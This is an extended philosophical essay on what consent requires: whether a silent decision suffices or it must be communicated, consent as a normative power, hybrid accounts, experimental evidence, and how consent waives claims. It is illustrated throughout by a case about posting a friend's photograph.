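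The reply answers the charge of equal blame, but anyone who gives it also accepts that the most serious sexual offences are those committed against a person's will, not merely without a word from them. Defenders of the mental view already say that it can be disrespectful to go ahead without asking, even when the other person is willing. Both sides can therefore criticise Alice mildly for posting a picture that Ben has silently agreed to, and more severely for posting one that he has decided she may not use. They still disagree about whether, in the milder case, she breached the duty that his consent would have removed. As Dougherty says, ranking the two cases by how bad they are doesn't answer that question.

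### Messages that go wrong

Alice rings Ben and asks whether she may post the picture from the beach or the one from the kitchen. He means to say "the kitchen" but says "the beach". If outward behaviour were enough for consent, he would have consented to the beach picture by accident. Dougherty requires an intention because he finds that result unwelcome. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also states that binding consent must involve the intention to give it. So Ben hasn't permitted the beach picture, though nobody could fairly blame Alice for posting it. A court might protect her on the ground of apparent consent, meaning her reasonable belief that he agreed. If an attempt to communicate is enough, he has permitted the kitchen picture, even though Alice thinks he doesn't want her to use it.

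Alice can't observe Ben's intentions any more than his other attitudes. Bolinger argues that requiring an intention therefore undermines a main reason for requiring communication, which was to let people know what they are permitted to do. She holds that communicating consent is ordinarily sufficient, whatever the speaker intends, and she limits what may count as communicating it. *Knotty Promises*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, defends the related idea that people can consent, or at least do something with the same moral effects, without intending to communicate what they are consenting to.

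An insincere yes is different, because the speaker chooses the words. Suppose Ben has privately decided that Alice may not post the picture, but tells her, "Sure, go ahead," to seem easy-going. On the mental view he has not consented, and Alice innocently wrongs him. The comparison with promising suggests that he has consented, since an insincere promise is still binding. On Dougherty's view, the answer depends on which intention consent requires. Ben has consented if he only has to intend to communicate a permission, but not if he must also intend to release Alice from her duty, in which case she is no better protected than on the mental view. It seems better to say that he consented, provided that nobody pressured him, because he knew what she would do on hearing his answer. Renzo's version of the mental view can reach much the same result, since he holds that people who deliberately mislead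 others in this way forfeit their claim.

Suppose a patient falls ill abroad and signs a form she can't read. If she thinks it is a receipt, she doesn't intend to consent, and her signature only looks like consent. But if she realises it is a consent form and signs because she trusts the doctors, she does intend to permit something, and the surgeon takes her signature as permission. She has communicated her permission to the surgeon, but the surgeon hasn't communicated to her what she is being asked to permit. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that a person who gives valid consent must understand what she is authorising. A theory that requires only that the surgeon receive her answer leaves out this condition.

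The other person may also fail to hear or understand a sincere yes. Dougherty discusses Tadros's example of a man who asks to borrow a shirt and hears only a mumble in reply. The man is reasonably unsure whether the owner has agreed, which suggests that there is a fact about whether the owner agreed even though the man hasn't understood the reply. People who think consent requires uptake, meaning that the other person recognizes it, will answer that he is unsure only whether the owner *tried* to agree. Dougherty thinks the example is unlikely to persuade either side. He also expects people to disagree about whether someone consents by giving permission in a language the other person doesn't speak.

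A message lost to a spam filter is the hardest case for the view that consent requires uptake. Ben emails Alice a yes on Tuesday, the filter catches it, and on Wednesday she gets tired of waiting and posts the picture. If trying to communicate consent is enough, she had his permission, although she didn't know it and can't take credit for it. If uptake is required, she didn't have it. Dougherty concedes that requiring uptake makes it harder for people to ensure that they consent when they want to, though it doesn't make them consent when they don't want to. He suspects this matters little in practice, because most people can get their message across with a bit of time and effort. But he admits he doesn't know how to justify giving weight to how often the problem arises.

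Suppose Alice finds the email on Thursday. Dougherty adapts the philosopher Hallie Liberto's account of promising, on which someone who posts a letter containing a promise can be bound before it arrives, provided that the other person eventually reads it. If the writer intercepts the letter, she was never bound. Applied to consent, this means that Alice had Ben's permission on Wednesday because she read his email on Thursday. Dougherty offers this as a way to reconcile uptake with delayed messages, not as proof that consent requires uptake. Oddly, whether Alice wronged Ben on Wednesday then depends on whether she reads his email before emptying her spam folder. It is simpler to say that Ben gave his permission on Tuesday and that Alice should have checked with him before posting, as part of what Dougherty elsewhere calls due diligence.

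## Consent as a normative power

Both sides agree that Ben was able to release Alice, whether his email did so when he sent it or only once she had read it. Philosophers call this ability a normative power. Hohfeld's definition of a power is too broad to distinguish it, because it covers any ability to change what people owe one another or may do. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* notes that even a lawbreaker exercises a power under this definition, because he makes himself liable to arrest.

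The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a narrower definition in 1972, in an exchange with Neil MacCormick. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, traces the phrase "normative power" to this exchange. Raz's counterexamples to Hohfeld were assaulting someone and moving house. Both change a person's legal position (someone who moves may owe taxes to a different town), but neither is the use of a legal power. According to Raz, an act exercises a normative power only if the reason it changes people's duties, rights or permissions is that it is desirable for people to be able to make such a change, by such an act, when they want to.

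Signing a will passes this test. The law gives the signature its effect so that people can decide who gets their property, and hardly anyone would sign a will for any other purpose. Moving house fails it, even when someone moves only to lower her taxes, because the law has other reasons for taxing people where they live. As Essert (2015) explains in *Legal Powers in Private Law*, intending the legal change on one occasion does not turn moving house into the exercise of a power. Consent seems to pass the test. Ben's yes ends Alice's duty because it is good for people to be able to let others do things that would otherwise wrong them.

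### Two dinner invitations

Essert compares two ways of getting a friend into a house for dinner. You can invite him to your own house, or you can tell your neighbour what a charming guest he is until she invites him to hers. Either way, he has permission to enter a house because you wanted him to have it. But you have a normative power only over your own house, and in the second case you got your neighbour to use her power over hers.

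Raz says that a power changes things "normatively" and not causally. Essert admits that it isn't entirely clear what this means, but Raz explains it by distinguishing an act's result from its consequences. The result is the change that makes the act what it is, while the consequences are whatever the act then causes. Your friend's permission to enter is the result of your inviting him, whereas the neighbour's invitation is a consequence of your praise. *Normative powers* (Pruss 2022), a blog post, gives a similar account of promising. The ability to utter the words is an ordinary natural one, but in the right context the utterance is part of what it is to be under the obligation, so it doesn't have to cause the obligation.

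In the photo case, Alice could solve her problem without Ben's consent by cropping him out. She would still have a duty not to post pictures of him without his permission, but it would no longer apply to this picture. If Ben says yes instead, his consent removes the duty without any change to the picture.

One worry is that Ben, too, has only changed a fact, namely whether he has said yes, and that a standing moral principle then makes the act permissible. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) presses this worry. Punching someone in the nose gives you a reason to make amends, much as a boulder falling in your path gives you a reason to swerve. She argues that a principle linking promises to obligations works in the same way, so it can't explain why the reasons we create by promising are especially "up to us", and she concludes that the explanation must lie in metaphysics. Raz's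 definition suggests a more modest answer. There may well be a principle behind every yes, but unlike any principle about boulders, the one behind Ben's yes is there to let him decide.

Raz's account is weaker on how we can tell whether a moral power exists. For an institutional power, we can look up the rules. In Murphy's example, a dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the conduct rules give the dean that power, even if it would be better for a faculty committee to decide. Morality has no such rulebook, and Raz held that a moral power exists if it is desirable that people have it. Murphy calls this step extraordinary and undefended, since things aren't generally true just because it would be good if they were. Raz had defended it, though, by arguing that if there were a duty to give to charity, people would give, and it is good that they give. Murphy replies that people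 would give if they *believed* they had the duty, whether or not they had it.

Murphy's argument is aimed at promises. He thinks social practices easily explain most other familiar powers, such as the power to make a gift, and someone could say the same of consent. On that view, Ben could still release Alice, but there would be a problem for anyone who tries to work out how consent operates by asking what it would be most valuable for consent to do.

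### Having a power and using it

Calling consent a normative power describes what a person can do with it. Whether consent is mental or communicative is a separate question about what she must do to use that power. Singh contrasts the intuition that consent is a mental action, an internal choice, with the intuition that it is a communicative act and therefore the exercise of a normative power. This common contrast treats the two questions as one. A legal system could, however unwisely, let people make wills just by thinking, without paper or witnesses, and they would still have the power to make wills.

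Singh cites Hurd to support the communicative side, but Hurd (2015), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, describes consent as a normative power that allows people to "author moral laws by will alone". Simons also calls consent a normative power, and thinks it is best seen as a mental action. He adds that people can use the power without knowing it. For example, a man plays football believing that he can sue anyone who injures him in an ordinary tackle, unless he has signed a release. He doesn't intend to waive any right, but he is willing to be tackled, and a court would rightly find that he consented. This is compatible with Raz's definition, which concerns why acts of a certain kind have their effect, not what each person understands about it.

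The idea of a normative power allows for private use. Chang imagines someone alone on her deathbed who forgives an enemy, who may be dead, and so gives herself a reason to see him differently, though Chang allows that forgiveness may not be a genuine power. Essert observes that on Raz's general account even making a decision can count as exercising a normative power. Hurd and Simons disagree with their opponents about whether consent is a power that someone can exercise entirely in her mind.

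Essert himself thinks that private law rules this out. An invitation changes the position of both host and guest. He argues that a fact about just one person is poorly suited to explain a change in the other's position, and that only communication is suitably about both. But a fact about one person can change another's position when the two are already connected. When a girl turns eighteen, her parents lose the authority to make many decisions for her, though her birthday is a fact about her alone. She and her parents are already connected as parent and child, and the owner's claim likewise connects an owner and a visitor before anyone speaks.

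### An intention meant for someone else

In *Permissive consent*, Manson's argument against silent consent starts from David Enoch's distinction between two ways of changing another person's reasons. If you tell a friend who is holding up an umbrella that the rain has stopped, you trigger a reason she already had to put it away in dry weather. A colonel who orders a soldier to attack creates a new reason. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving, because the soldier has a duty just because the colonel meant to give him one and had the authority to do so. If a dictator's son with no military rank tells the soldier to attack, that is a threat rather than an order, though the soldier may obey out of fear of the father.

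The colonel can shout, wave or use an agreed code such as "The sun is out in Florida." Manson thinks the words matter little as long as they serve the right intention. He extends the account from giving reasons to changing them, because a colonel who calls off an attack must also intend the soldier to recognise what he is doing, and calling it off removes a duty, as consent does. In Ben's case, consent involves four things.

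1. Ben intends to change Alice's reasons, so that his claim no longer counts against posting the picture.
2. He intends her to recognise this intention.
3. He intends the change to depend on her recognising it.
4. He does something aimed at fulfilling these intentions.

A purely private act can't meet the fourth condition, because Ben can't sensibly aim for Alice to recognise an act she could never detect. Manson concludes that a mental decision is no more an act of consent than deciding to give an order is giving one. His view also differs from the theory that consent is a mental act plus a signal, since he takes Ben's yes to be the consent itself.

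One objection is that Ben's silent decision changes Alice's objective reasons, the ones she really has, and that telling her changes only her subjective reasons, the ones she is aware of. Manson replies that the silent decision would then merely trigger a change in her reasons, as the end of the rain does. A surgeon who received a signed consent form and said, "Thank you, I shall take that information into account," would have misunderstood it. The patient was exercising her final authority over whether the surgeon could operate, not supplying information for the surgeon to weigh.

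The surgeon's reply does sound absurd, but defenders of the mental view can explain why. Like their opponents, they think the patient's decision is final, and they disagree only about when she made it. Manson's treatment of unread messages raises a greater difficulty for his view. If you leave a note saying that a friend may borrow your motorcycle, and she takes it without seeing the note, he holds that she is blameworthy but does not wrong you. So her duty not to take it ended even though she didn't recognise your consent. This is consistent, because Manson requires only that you *aim* at recognition. But if a duty can end without anyone noticing, it is harder to see why the note is needed.

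Manson also describes a case in which a motorcycle's owner does speak. A woman buys a vintage motorcycle that she believes is broken. Her boss asks to ride it, and to please him she tells him to come round and do so, planning to look surprised when it won't start. It starts, and he rides it away. On the mental view she never consented, since she would have refused had she known that it worked. Manson thinks it hard to see how the boss wrongs her. A reviewer suggested to him that she had consented on condition that the motorcycle worked, but it is odd to attribute such conditional consent to her, especially if she had disabled the motorcycle herself as a precaution.

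### Changing how someone deliberates

Tadros reaches a similar conclusion from the function of duties. According to Renzo's account of the argument, Tadros holds that a duty's main function is to constrain the practical reasoning of the person who has it. A doctor with five patients who need organs should not regard letting a sixth die as an option, even though it would save the five. Similarly, while Alice owes Ben a duty not to post the picture, she should not regard posting it as an option, however good it is. When Ben consents, he removes that constraint, so he must intend to affect how she deliberates. But nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible, and Ben knows that he can't affect her deliberation without communicating with her. So he can't consent without at least trying to communicate. Tadros adds that it seems incoherent to claim to consent to someone's act while intending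 to keep the consent secret from them.

Tadros has since weakened the requirement. In *Consent, Intent, and Communication* (2024), the abstract of a talk, he writes that an attempt to communicate is the central way of consenting but not a necessary one. Ben must intend to permit the posting, and he carries out that intention by intending Alice to understand that he has permitted it. This might cover a case where Ben hears Carla start to tell Alice that he has agreed, and lets her go on so that Alice will know. It still excludes anyone who believes that she can't affect the other person's deliberation. Hurd's patient, who can neither speak nor move and knows it, therefore can't consent to anything, which many people will find hard to accept.

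The abstract also shows that Tadros and Manson would describe the motorcycle case differently. For Tadros, someone who communicates an intention to permit an act, but doesn't have that intention, is pretending to consent. She may forfeit her claim without having consented. Both descriptions allow that the boss didn't wrong her, so the case doesn't show which philosopher is right.

### The father at the camera

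Renzo makes two replies to Tadros. One is that even if it is incoherent to consent while meaning to keep the consent secret, most people who decide something silently have no such plan. Ben may intend to tell Alice tomorrow, and it doesn't follow from his silence that he hasn't consented today.

Renzo's main reply is the case of a father who watches his estranged son on a security camera and silently lets him take money from the car. The father knows that he can't reach his son, so on Tadros's account he can't consent. Renzo answers that without the power to consent here, the father couldn't prevent the wrong his son intends to do him. With that power, he can prevent it by consenting, or decline to consent if he would prefer to be wronged and have whatever remedy that brings.

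Consent gives the father no control over whether he loses the money, only over whether he is the victim of a theft. The philosopher David Owens thinks the whole purpose of consent is to give us this kind of control. He distinguishes our interest in what happens to us, which choice serves, from our "normative interest" in whether what happens wrongs us, which consent serves. Choice and consent usually go together. For example, a patient who consents to dental treatment normally also chooses to have it, but she could consent without choosing it. Similarly, as Renzo points out, you might let a friend use your car to show that she matters to you, without caring whether she ever drives it.

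Renzo accepts that people have this interest but thinks consent also serves our interest in guiding what others do, so that they take our money only if we have agreed. That is why something seems to be missing in the camera case. The father has fitted his decision to what his son was going to do anyway, when the son should have fitted his actions to his father's decision. Renzo calls this consent "defective" and holds that consent in the full sense also requires the other person to respond to the decision. He seems right against Owens here. If Ben cared only about not being wronged, he could secure that by silently agreeing to whatever Alice was about to post, but few people would regard that as much control over their pictures.

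Owens's view also leaves open whether silent consent is possible. A normative interest seems to support it, since people would have the most control over what wrongs them if they could consent just by making up their minds. Yet Renzo lists Owens among the philosophers who think consent must be communicated. Dougherty adds that one could think it appropriate for people to control the duties others owe them without basing this on any interest.

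The camera case fairly challenges Tadros but does little to prove him wrong. Cornell's idea that people can forgive in advance allows another description, on which the father gives up his complaint before his son touches the money, but the son still steals it. Renzo prefers his own description because the power to prevent the wrong would be valuable to the father. Murphy rejects this step from "it would be good" to "it is so". Renzo acknowledges that he relies on it, calling it "a big if" and asking his readers to grant it for the sake of argument.

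### Permissions and delegated powers

A person who consents uses a power but doesn't transfer it. When Ben says yes, Alice receives a permission, which Essert calls a liberty. This doesn't let her release anyone else from a duty to Ben. If Carla's cousin wants to print the picture on a mug, he has to ask Ben, even though Alice has permission to post it.

Suppose that Alice also tells her software agent to accept the photo app's terms on her behalf whenever the company updates them. By appointing the agent, she has given it a power to change what she owes the company and what the company may do with her pictures (leaving aside when the law would hold her to contracts that her software makes). An offer in contract law also confers a power, as Murphy explains. If Alice offers to sell Carla a print for ten pounds, Carla can put both of them under an obligation by accepting. If Alice just says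 that Carla may borrow the print, Carla can only choose whether to borrow it.

People can also have a power that they are not permitted to use. A shop assistant whose manager has told her not to sell the display model may still be able to sell it to a customer who doesn't know about the instruction. If she does, the customer owns it, though her manager can discipline her for selling it.

Singh blurs this distinction when he describes consent as a communicative act "conferring powers on the recipient" and later in the same paper writes that its meaning is to "empower the consentee". His example is giving up one's moral objections to what the other person will do. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, giving up an objection confers a permission, and the only power involved is Ben's. "Empower" is still reasonable in everyday English, since Alice can now do something that she couldn't properly do before.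 Singh uses "power" in the stricter sense when he discusses "consentability", the power that a system accords its participants to issue particular kinds of consent.

The slip is harmless for a person, because nobody who hears "sure, post it" thinks she may now make decisions for Ben. But a program has only what its designers have told it to record. Renzo allows for delegating such decisions, and Ben could do so by telling Alice that she can decide who uses his pictures. So Alice's agent must record what Ben has allowed Alice to do separately from what he has allowed her to decide for him. If it recorded his yes to one party picture as permission to decide for him, it might tell Carla's cousin to go ahead with the mug.

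## Accounts that combine attitude, behaviour and the receiver's response

Ben's silent decision may seem too private to release Alice, and a yes he blurts out by mistake may seem too accidental. A philosopher who shares both worries can adopt a hybrid account, on which consent requires an attitude and behaviour that expresses it. Ben then consents only if he decides that Alice may post the picture and does something to show it. Dougherty's view is a hybrid because it requires an intention and public behaviour.

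Hybrid theorists disagree about which part counts as consent. Many say consent is the outward act, as long as the person performs it intentionally. Others say the behaviour alone is consent, though it may have no moral effect without the right attitude. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, reads Bolinger as holding a looser hybrid view, on which either an attitude or a communication is enough.

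### Two duties instead of one

Keiser argues that the mental and communicative views are each partly right, but both wrongly assume that only one kind of thing can be consent. She starts from what consent does. It shows the agency of the person giving it, concerns a particular act, and removes a duty owed to that person. She thinks attitudes and behaviour can both do this.

She deliberately uses simple definitions. Ben gives mental consent if he is not opposed to Alice's posting the picture, and behavioural consent if he does something that signals to her that he is not opposed. Readers who prefer a more demanding attitude, such as waiving a claim, can substitute it without affecting the argument. The argument has three premises.

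1. For some acts, doing the act to someone who lacks the right attitude wrongs her.
2. Running an unjustified risk of wronging someone also wrongs her.
3. A signal from that person can make the risk small enough to be justified.

If this is right, Ben's attitude removes a duty not to act against his wishes, and his signal removes a duty not to take unreasonable chances with them. So neither is the *unique* source of consent's effect, and neither is *essential* to consent in the sense of being enough on its own in every case. If Ben is willing but hasn't signalled it, Alice may still wrong him by taking the chance. If he signals yes but is opposed, she takes no unreasonable chance, but she still wrongs him, perhaps blamelessly, by acting against his wishes. Keiser's main example is sex between people who barely know each other and must rely mostly on each other's behaviour. A surgeon meeting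 a new patient is in a similar position.

Defenders of the mental view reply that someone who takes the chance and gets lucky is culpable but has done no wrong. Keiser answers that being culpable with respect to one act can involve doing wrong in another. Blowing up a building without checking whether anyone is inside is wrong, even if it turns out to be empty. Her opponents could accept this and still deny that the risk wrongs *Ben*. She replies with a test associated with the philosopher Stephen Darwall: if you break a duty you owed to someone, that person can legitimately blame you and hold you to account. If a stranger fires a partly loaded gun at a woman's head, she can certainly blame the stranger and hold them to account, even if the chamber was empty.

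Taking such risks can surely wrong people, but a signal may not remove the duty not to take them in the way that consent does. Suppose Carla, who is always reliable about such things, tells Alice that Ben doesn't mind. This lowers the risk as much as a signal from Ben would, though Ben has done nothing. So the duty seems to depend on Alice's evidence, and Ben's signal is just one way of supplying it. Keiser makes a similar objection to the theory that what people may do depends only on their evidence. She says that, on that theory, the consent-giver may cause a change in what the other person may do but doesn't settle it. Her own account of behavioural consent seems open to the same objection. Ben's signal would be like praising a friend to your neighbour until she invites him to dinner, where you help him get permission to come without using any power of your own to grant it.

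### Why a hybrid may ask for too much

On a hybrid account, Alice lacks Ben's consent if he is opposed, and also if he is willing but has said nothing. Keiser objects that this hides two separate wrongs. Acting against Ben's wishes and risking doing so are wrong for different reasons, and combining an attitude with a signal only adds those reasons together. Dougherty can partly meet this objection, since he already ranks acting without communicated consent as a lesser wrong than acting against someone's will, but this reply concedes much of Keiser's point.

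She also gives a counterexample. Mona and Lisa are long-term partners who trust each other. One morning Lisa sleeps through her alarm, and Mona wakes her with a kiss. Lisa consents to the kiss in her mind but gives no signal. (Keiser suggests that anyone who doubts that sleepers have such attitudes can imagine that Lisa is only pretending to be asleep.) Mona knows Lisa well enough that the risk is small. Keiser concludes that Mona does not wrong Lisa in either way, whereas a hybrid account implies that Mona lacked consent.

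A hybrid theorist could answer that Lisa gave a standing permission long ago, much as people let their partners borrow an umbrella without asking each time. Keiser rejects a similar reply because preferences change, so someone who consents once has not consented to every later occasion. That is true, but if Lisa can withdraw a standing permission at any time, giving it doesn't mean she consented for ever.

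Keiser's pluralism also gives more weight to attitudes than to signals. She says in a note that she is less sure a signal can make an act permissible when the attitude is missing. In practice, then, Ben must be willing and Alice must have good enough grounds for believing that he is. This is close to a hybrid account that requires evidence instead of behaviour.

### Full and defective consent

Renzo also requires more than an attitude, but he places the extra requirement on the consent-receiver. He thinks consent should guide what others do, and a decision can't guide someone who ignores it, so he holds that full consent has three parts.

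1. The consent-giver decides to waive the claim.
2. There is some sign of that decision.
3. The consent-receiver acts in response to the sign.

If only the decision is present, as with the father at the security camera, the consent is defective. It removes the claim but leaves a "moral remainder", such as a duty to apologise, compensate or explain.

The sign can be behaviour rather than a message. Renzo thinks siblings or close friends can sometimes tell from how one of them acts that she has made up her mind. But predicting what she would decide is not enough, because the prediction would be the same if she had decided otherwise.

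In the father's case, the son ought to apologise and perhaps give the money back, although his father has no claim to either. An apology that nobody can demand may sound odd, so Renzo compares it with forgiveness. Someone who forgives an unrepentant wrongdoer gives up her claims against him, but he still ought to repent. Renzo also imagines soldiers so enraged that they are about to charge without waiting for the order. Their general orders the charge to save face. The order is binding, and a soldier who did not charge would be liable to punishment, but the general has fitted his command to what the soldiers were going to do anyway.

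A defender of the mental view can explain more simply why the son owes an apology, by saying that he acted culpably. Renzo replies by changing the case so that the son needs the money to prevent some terrible event. The son is then no longer culpable, but Renzo thinks he may still owe his father an apology or at least an explanation, because he wasn't responding to his father's decision. That seems right, but the defective consent may not be the reason. Anyone who takes another person's money without knowing they have permission should probably explain themselves afterwards, however good their reason for taking it.

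Renzo's claims about the son's duty are also in some tension. He holds that responding to the consent-giver's decision is part of the primary duty not to act without full consent, rather than a further duty to check. If so, the son has broken the duty he owed his father, and it is hard to see how his father has waived every claim that went with it.

*Consent, uptake, and wronging* avoids this tension by going further than Renzo. It argues that the consent-receiver gets no permission without uptake, and that people who need someone's consent owe it to that person to take the consent into account when deciding what to do. On this view, the son would have no permission at all. Renzo would object that the father then loses a valuable form of control just because his son takes no notice of him.

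### The device that lights up

Renzo's imagined device lights up when its wearer waives a claim. He uses it to distinguish responding to a decision from being told about it. Suppose a friend waits for the light before taking the wearer's car. Renzo counts this as full consent because it involves a decision, a sign and a response. But the wearer hasn't communicated, at least in the sense philosophers take from Paul Grice, in which speaker and listener cooperate and each intends the other to take what they say in a certain way.

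The example suggests that communication matters to consent as evidence of a decision, and that other evidence could replace it. Renzo adds that critics help his case if they call this unrealistic because people can't reliably read each other's decisions. These critics assume that communication serves to reveal what someone has decided, which is what defenders of the mental view have always said. Even the shared understanding that Healey values seems possible without communication, if the wearer knows that her friend waited for the light.

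But the device example doesn't show that the decision takes effect before the light comes on. Someone could hold that consent needs a public sign, intended or not, and that the consent is complete only when the light comes on. To argue against that view, Renzo needs the example of the father at the camera, whose decision produces no sign that his son could see.

### One picture, five cases

Suppose the picture shows Ben in a hospital bed, so that he clearly has a claim and the stakes are high. The table applies the three accounts to this case. Keiser and Renzo don't discuss such a picture, but the table's verdicts for them follow from their general accounts.

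| Case | Hybrid account | Keiser | Renzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben decides yes and texts Alice, who reads the text and posts | Consent | No wrong | Full consent |
| Ben decides yes but says nothing, and Alice posts without asking | No consent, so she wrongs him | She wrongs him by gambling, but not by acting against his wishes | Defective consent, so she should apologise, but he has no claim to it |
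| Ben means to refuse but says yes by a slip of the tongue | No consent, so a blameless wrong | A blameless wrong, because she acts against his wishes | No consent, unless the slip forfeits his claim |
| Ben decides yes, and Alice posts when his device lights up | No consent, unless the light counts as behaviour | No wrong | Full consent |
| Ben is missing and has silently decided yes, and Alice posts to help the search | No consent, but the emergency justifies posting | No wrong, because the risk was justified | Defective consent, so she should at least explain herself |

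Much of the disagreement about the silent yes is about wording. On all three accounts, Alice has done something she should regret, though it would have been worse if Ben had decided against the posting. This is true whether we say that he didn't consent, that he consented only mentally or that his consent was defective.

The accounts differ on what Ben can demand. Suppose a magazine pays Alice for the picture. On the hybrid account, Ben can complain about the posting itself and perhaps ask for the money. On Keiser's, he can complain only about the risk she took, which did not materialise. Renzo would say that Ben has waived his claim over the posting but can still object that not asking him was disrespectful.

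The disagreement over the device case is merely verbal if a hybrid theorist counts the light as behaviour. If he insists that Ben must do something outwardly, the disagreement is real, though nobody is likely to face such a case soon. Keiser and Renzo also disagree about the search for Ben. Once the risk is justified and Ben is willing, Keiser can identify no remaining wrong, but Renzo still thinks something is missing.

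Keiser's and Renzo's accounts also disagree about Mona and Lisa, and here Keiser's does better. Mona relied on what she knew about Lisa from the past, not on a sign that Lisa had decided anything that morning. On Renzo's account Lisa's consent was therefore defective, so Mona should apologise or explain herself, which seems too much to ask for a welcome kiss between partners.

Alice's agent can't observe Ben's decisions, so all three accounts give it reason to get a clear sign from him before it posts the hospital picture. The accounts differ when the agent has plenty of evidence about Ben but no sign from him. Only Keiser's account might then let it post the picture without leaving Alice anything to put right.

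### What ordinary speakers mean by consent

An opponent of Keiser could accept that there are two wrongs but insist that only one involves consent. Keiser replies that this begs the question, because the everyday notion of consent fits attitudes and behaviour equally well. Her evidence is mostly that philosophers and the public disagree about this notion. Experiments could provide better evidence, but few have been done. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, remarked that little was known about how ordinary people reason about whether consent is valid. No experiment seems to have directly compared a silent decision with an expressed one.

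The nearest evidence comes from studies of sexual consent. In *Consent, wantedness, and pleasure*, Hills, Seib and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments in which university students read descriptions of sexual encounters and judged whether each was rape. The descriptions varied in whether the person consented to the encounter, wanted it and found it pleasurable. Under the law the paper cites, only consent is relevant, but when there was no consent, the students' answers also depended on whether the person had wanted the encounter. This supports the mental view only indirectly, since people can want something without deciding to permit it, and the students were judging rape, not consent.

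Some participants in *The Effect of Passively Viewing a Consent Campaign Video on Attitudes Toward Rape* wrote about consent when they explained their answers. Several called a non-consensual encounter consensual because the person wanted it, but many said that "giving in" was a form of consent, which bases consent on outward behaviour. Researchers also use different definitions of consent. *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample* describes three: internal willingness, behaviour that others may interpret as willingness, and explicit agreement. Surveys that use different definitions may therefore measure different things.

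In *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025) report a larger set of experiments, with 1,232 participants in total, on what people infer when someone expresses consent. People connected such expressions with being on the receiving end of an act and accepting it for the sake of something else, as a patient accepts surgery to get well. The results don't show whether people think this attitude would have been enough without the expression.

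In other experiments, the person always says yes and the circumstances vary. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that participants were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity for autonomous decisions, in cases about sex, medicine and letting the police in. Knobe's *In a Deeper Sense* describes a story in which a woman says yes but has an intellectual disability that affects her ability to decide. Participants neither agreed nor disagreed that her yes "didn't count as consent". Knobe suggests that a word can apply in a superficial sense but not in a deeper one, as a usurper is king but not the true king. If "consent" works like that, Keiser is right that the word is ambiguous, though perhaps not between attitude and behaviour. Sommers's earlier experiments on deception also start with someone who has agreed.

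To test this directly, researchers would vary the decision and the expression separately, using cases such as Ben's silent yes and his slip of the tongue. They would also need to ask participants separately whether Ben consented, whether Alice wronged him and whether she is to blame. Otherwise, participants who think she behaved badly might say he didn't consent just to show their disapproval.

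## How consent makes an intrusion legitimate, and when it fails to

Ben decides that Alice may post the picture of him in his hospital bed and tells her so, and she posts it because he gave her permission. On every account so far, he has consented. The picture exposes him just as much as it would have if he had refused, so we need to explain why posting it no longer wrongs him. On the waiver account, his consent removes his claim against her posting it, so she infringes nothing. On the justification account, the claim remains, but his consent gives her a good enough reason to act against it, much as an emergency would.

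Most writers on consent assume the waiver account, and often build it into their definitions. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent as consent that waives a right, and Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines it as consent that releases someone from a duty. Definitions can't settle which account is right, but the two accounts differ over what Alice and Ben owe each other afterwards.

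### Compensation, regret and revocation

*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a well-known American case, illustrates a justified infringement. A ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. The storm justified using the dock, but the dock owner still had a claim.

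If consent, like the storm, only justified infringing a claim, compensation would still be due, and dinner guests would owe their hosts for wear on the carpet. Suppose Ben's colleagues tease him about the hospital gown. He accepted that risk when he consented, and Alice owes him nothing for it, which suggests that his consent removed the claim. Sponsors of medical trials sometimes compensate injured volunteers who consented to the risks, but this is fair because the volunteers bear those risks for other people's benefit, whether or not anyone infringed a claim.

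Regret also supports the waiver account. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an apology. A surgeon may be sorry that an operation hurts, but it would be odd for her to apologise to a consenting patient for cutting him. Ben's own regret would not show that Alice wronged him, just as the host's regret did not make the boring guest a trespasser.

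Revocation is harder to explain on the waiver account. If Ben's claim never went away, changing his mind removes Alice's justification. If he waived the claim, it is less clear how he gets it back, since someone who gives away a book can't recover it by regretting the gift. The best answer is that Ben released Alice from her duty only for as long as he let the permission stand, and kept his general claim over pictures of himself, just as someone who lends a book still owns it. So if he changes his mind on Friday, Alice did not wrong him by posting the picture on Thursday, but she now owes it to him to take it down.

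The justification account is still useful when someone revokes consent at a bad moment. If a patient under local anaesthetic tells the surgeon to stop halfway through, he regains his claim not to be cut or stitched. The surgeon must abandon the operation, but she may close the wound first, because leaving it open would be dangerous.

### What consent leaves in place

Consent usually permits only a particular act by a particular person. As Millum and Bromwich put it, a patient who lets her doctor draw blood does not permit anyone else to stick a needle in her arm, or the doctor to hug her. Suppose the picture of Ben also shows a whiteboard with the names of other patients on the ward. Ben's consent does not affect their claims, and Alice would wrong them by posting the picture.

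An act can also be wrong without infringing anyone's claim. If Ben's mother doesn't know he is ill, seeing the picture on Alice's page would be a cruel way to find out. That is a reason not to post it, even if his mother has no claim to be told first. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen 2026), a survey of consent across American law, makes a similar point about contracts. If a deal harms people who didn't agree to it, the parties' agreement is no longer a reason to presume that the deal is good for society.

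People may be unable to waive some of their claims. Levinson and Pozen give the legal examples of selling body parts and votes, where the seller's consent is legally irrelevant. The usual moral example is slavery, since most people think that nobody can make their own enslavement permissible by agreeing to it. Raz's account suggests that people have the power to consent because it is good for them to have it. If so, this limit is easy to explain, because people make mistakes and hardly anyone would ever benefit from being able to authorise their own enslavement. The ban on selling votes may have a different basis, because it also protects other voters.

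Nobody can waive another person's claim, and a majority vote doesn't change this. If four of the five friends in the group photo want it online, Alice still has a duty to Carla not to post it, unless Carla agreed beforehand to go along with the majority. A parent can consent to a child's operation because the law gives parents authority to decide for their children, but Alice has no such authority over Carla.

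Singh proposes a broader rule for software agents, under which everyone an action might adversely affect should ideally consent to it. This seems too broad, because it would call for consent from people who have no claim to waive, such as a former girlfriend of Ben's who is miserable to see him enjoying himself at a party.
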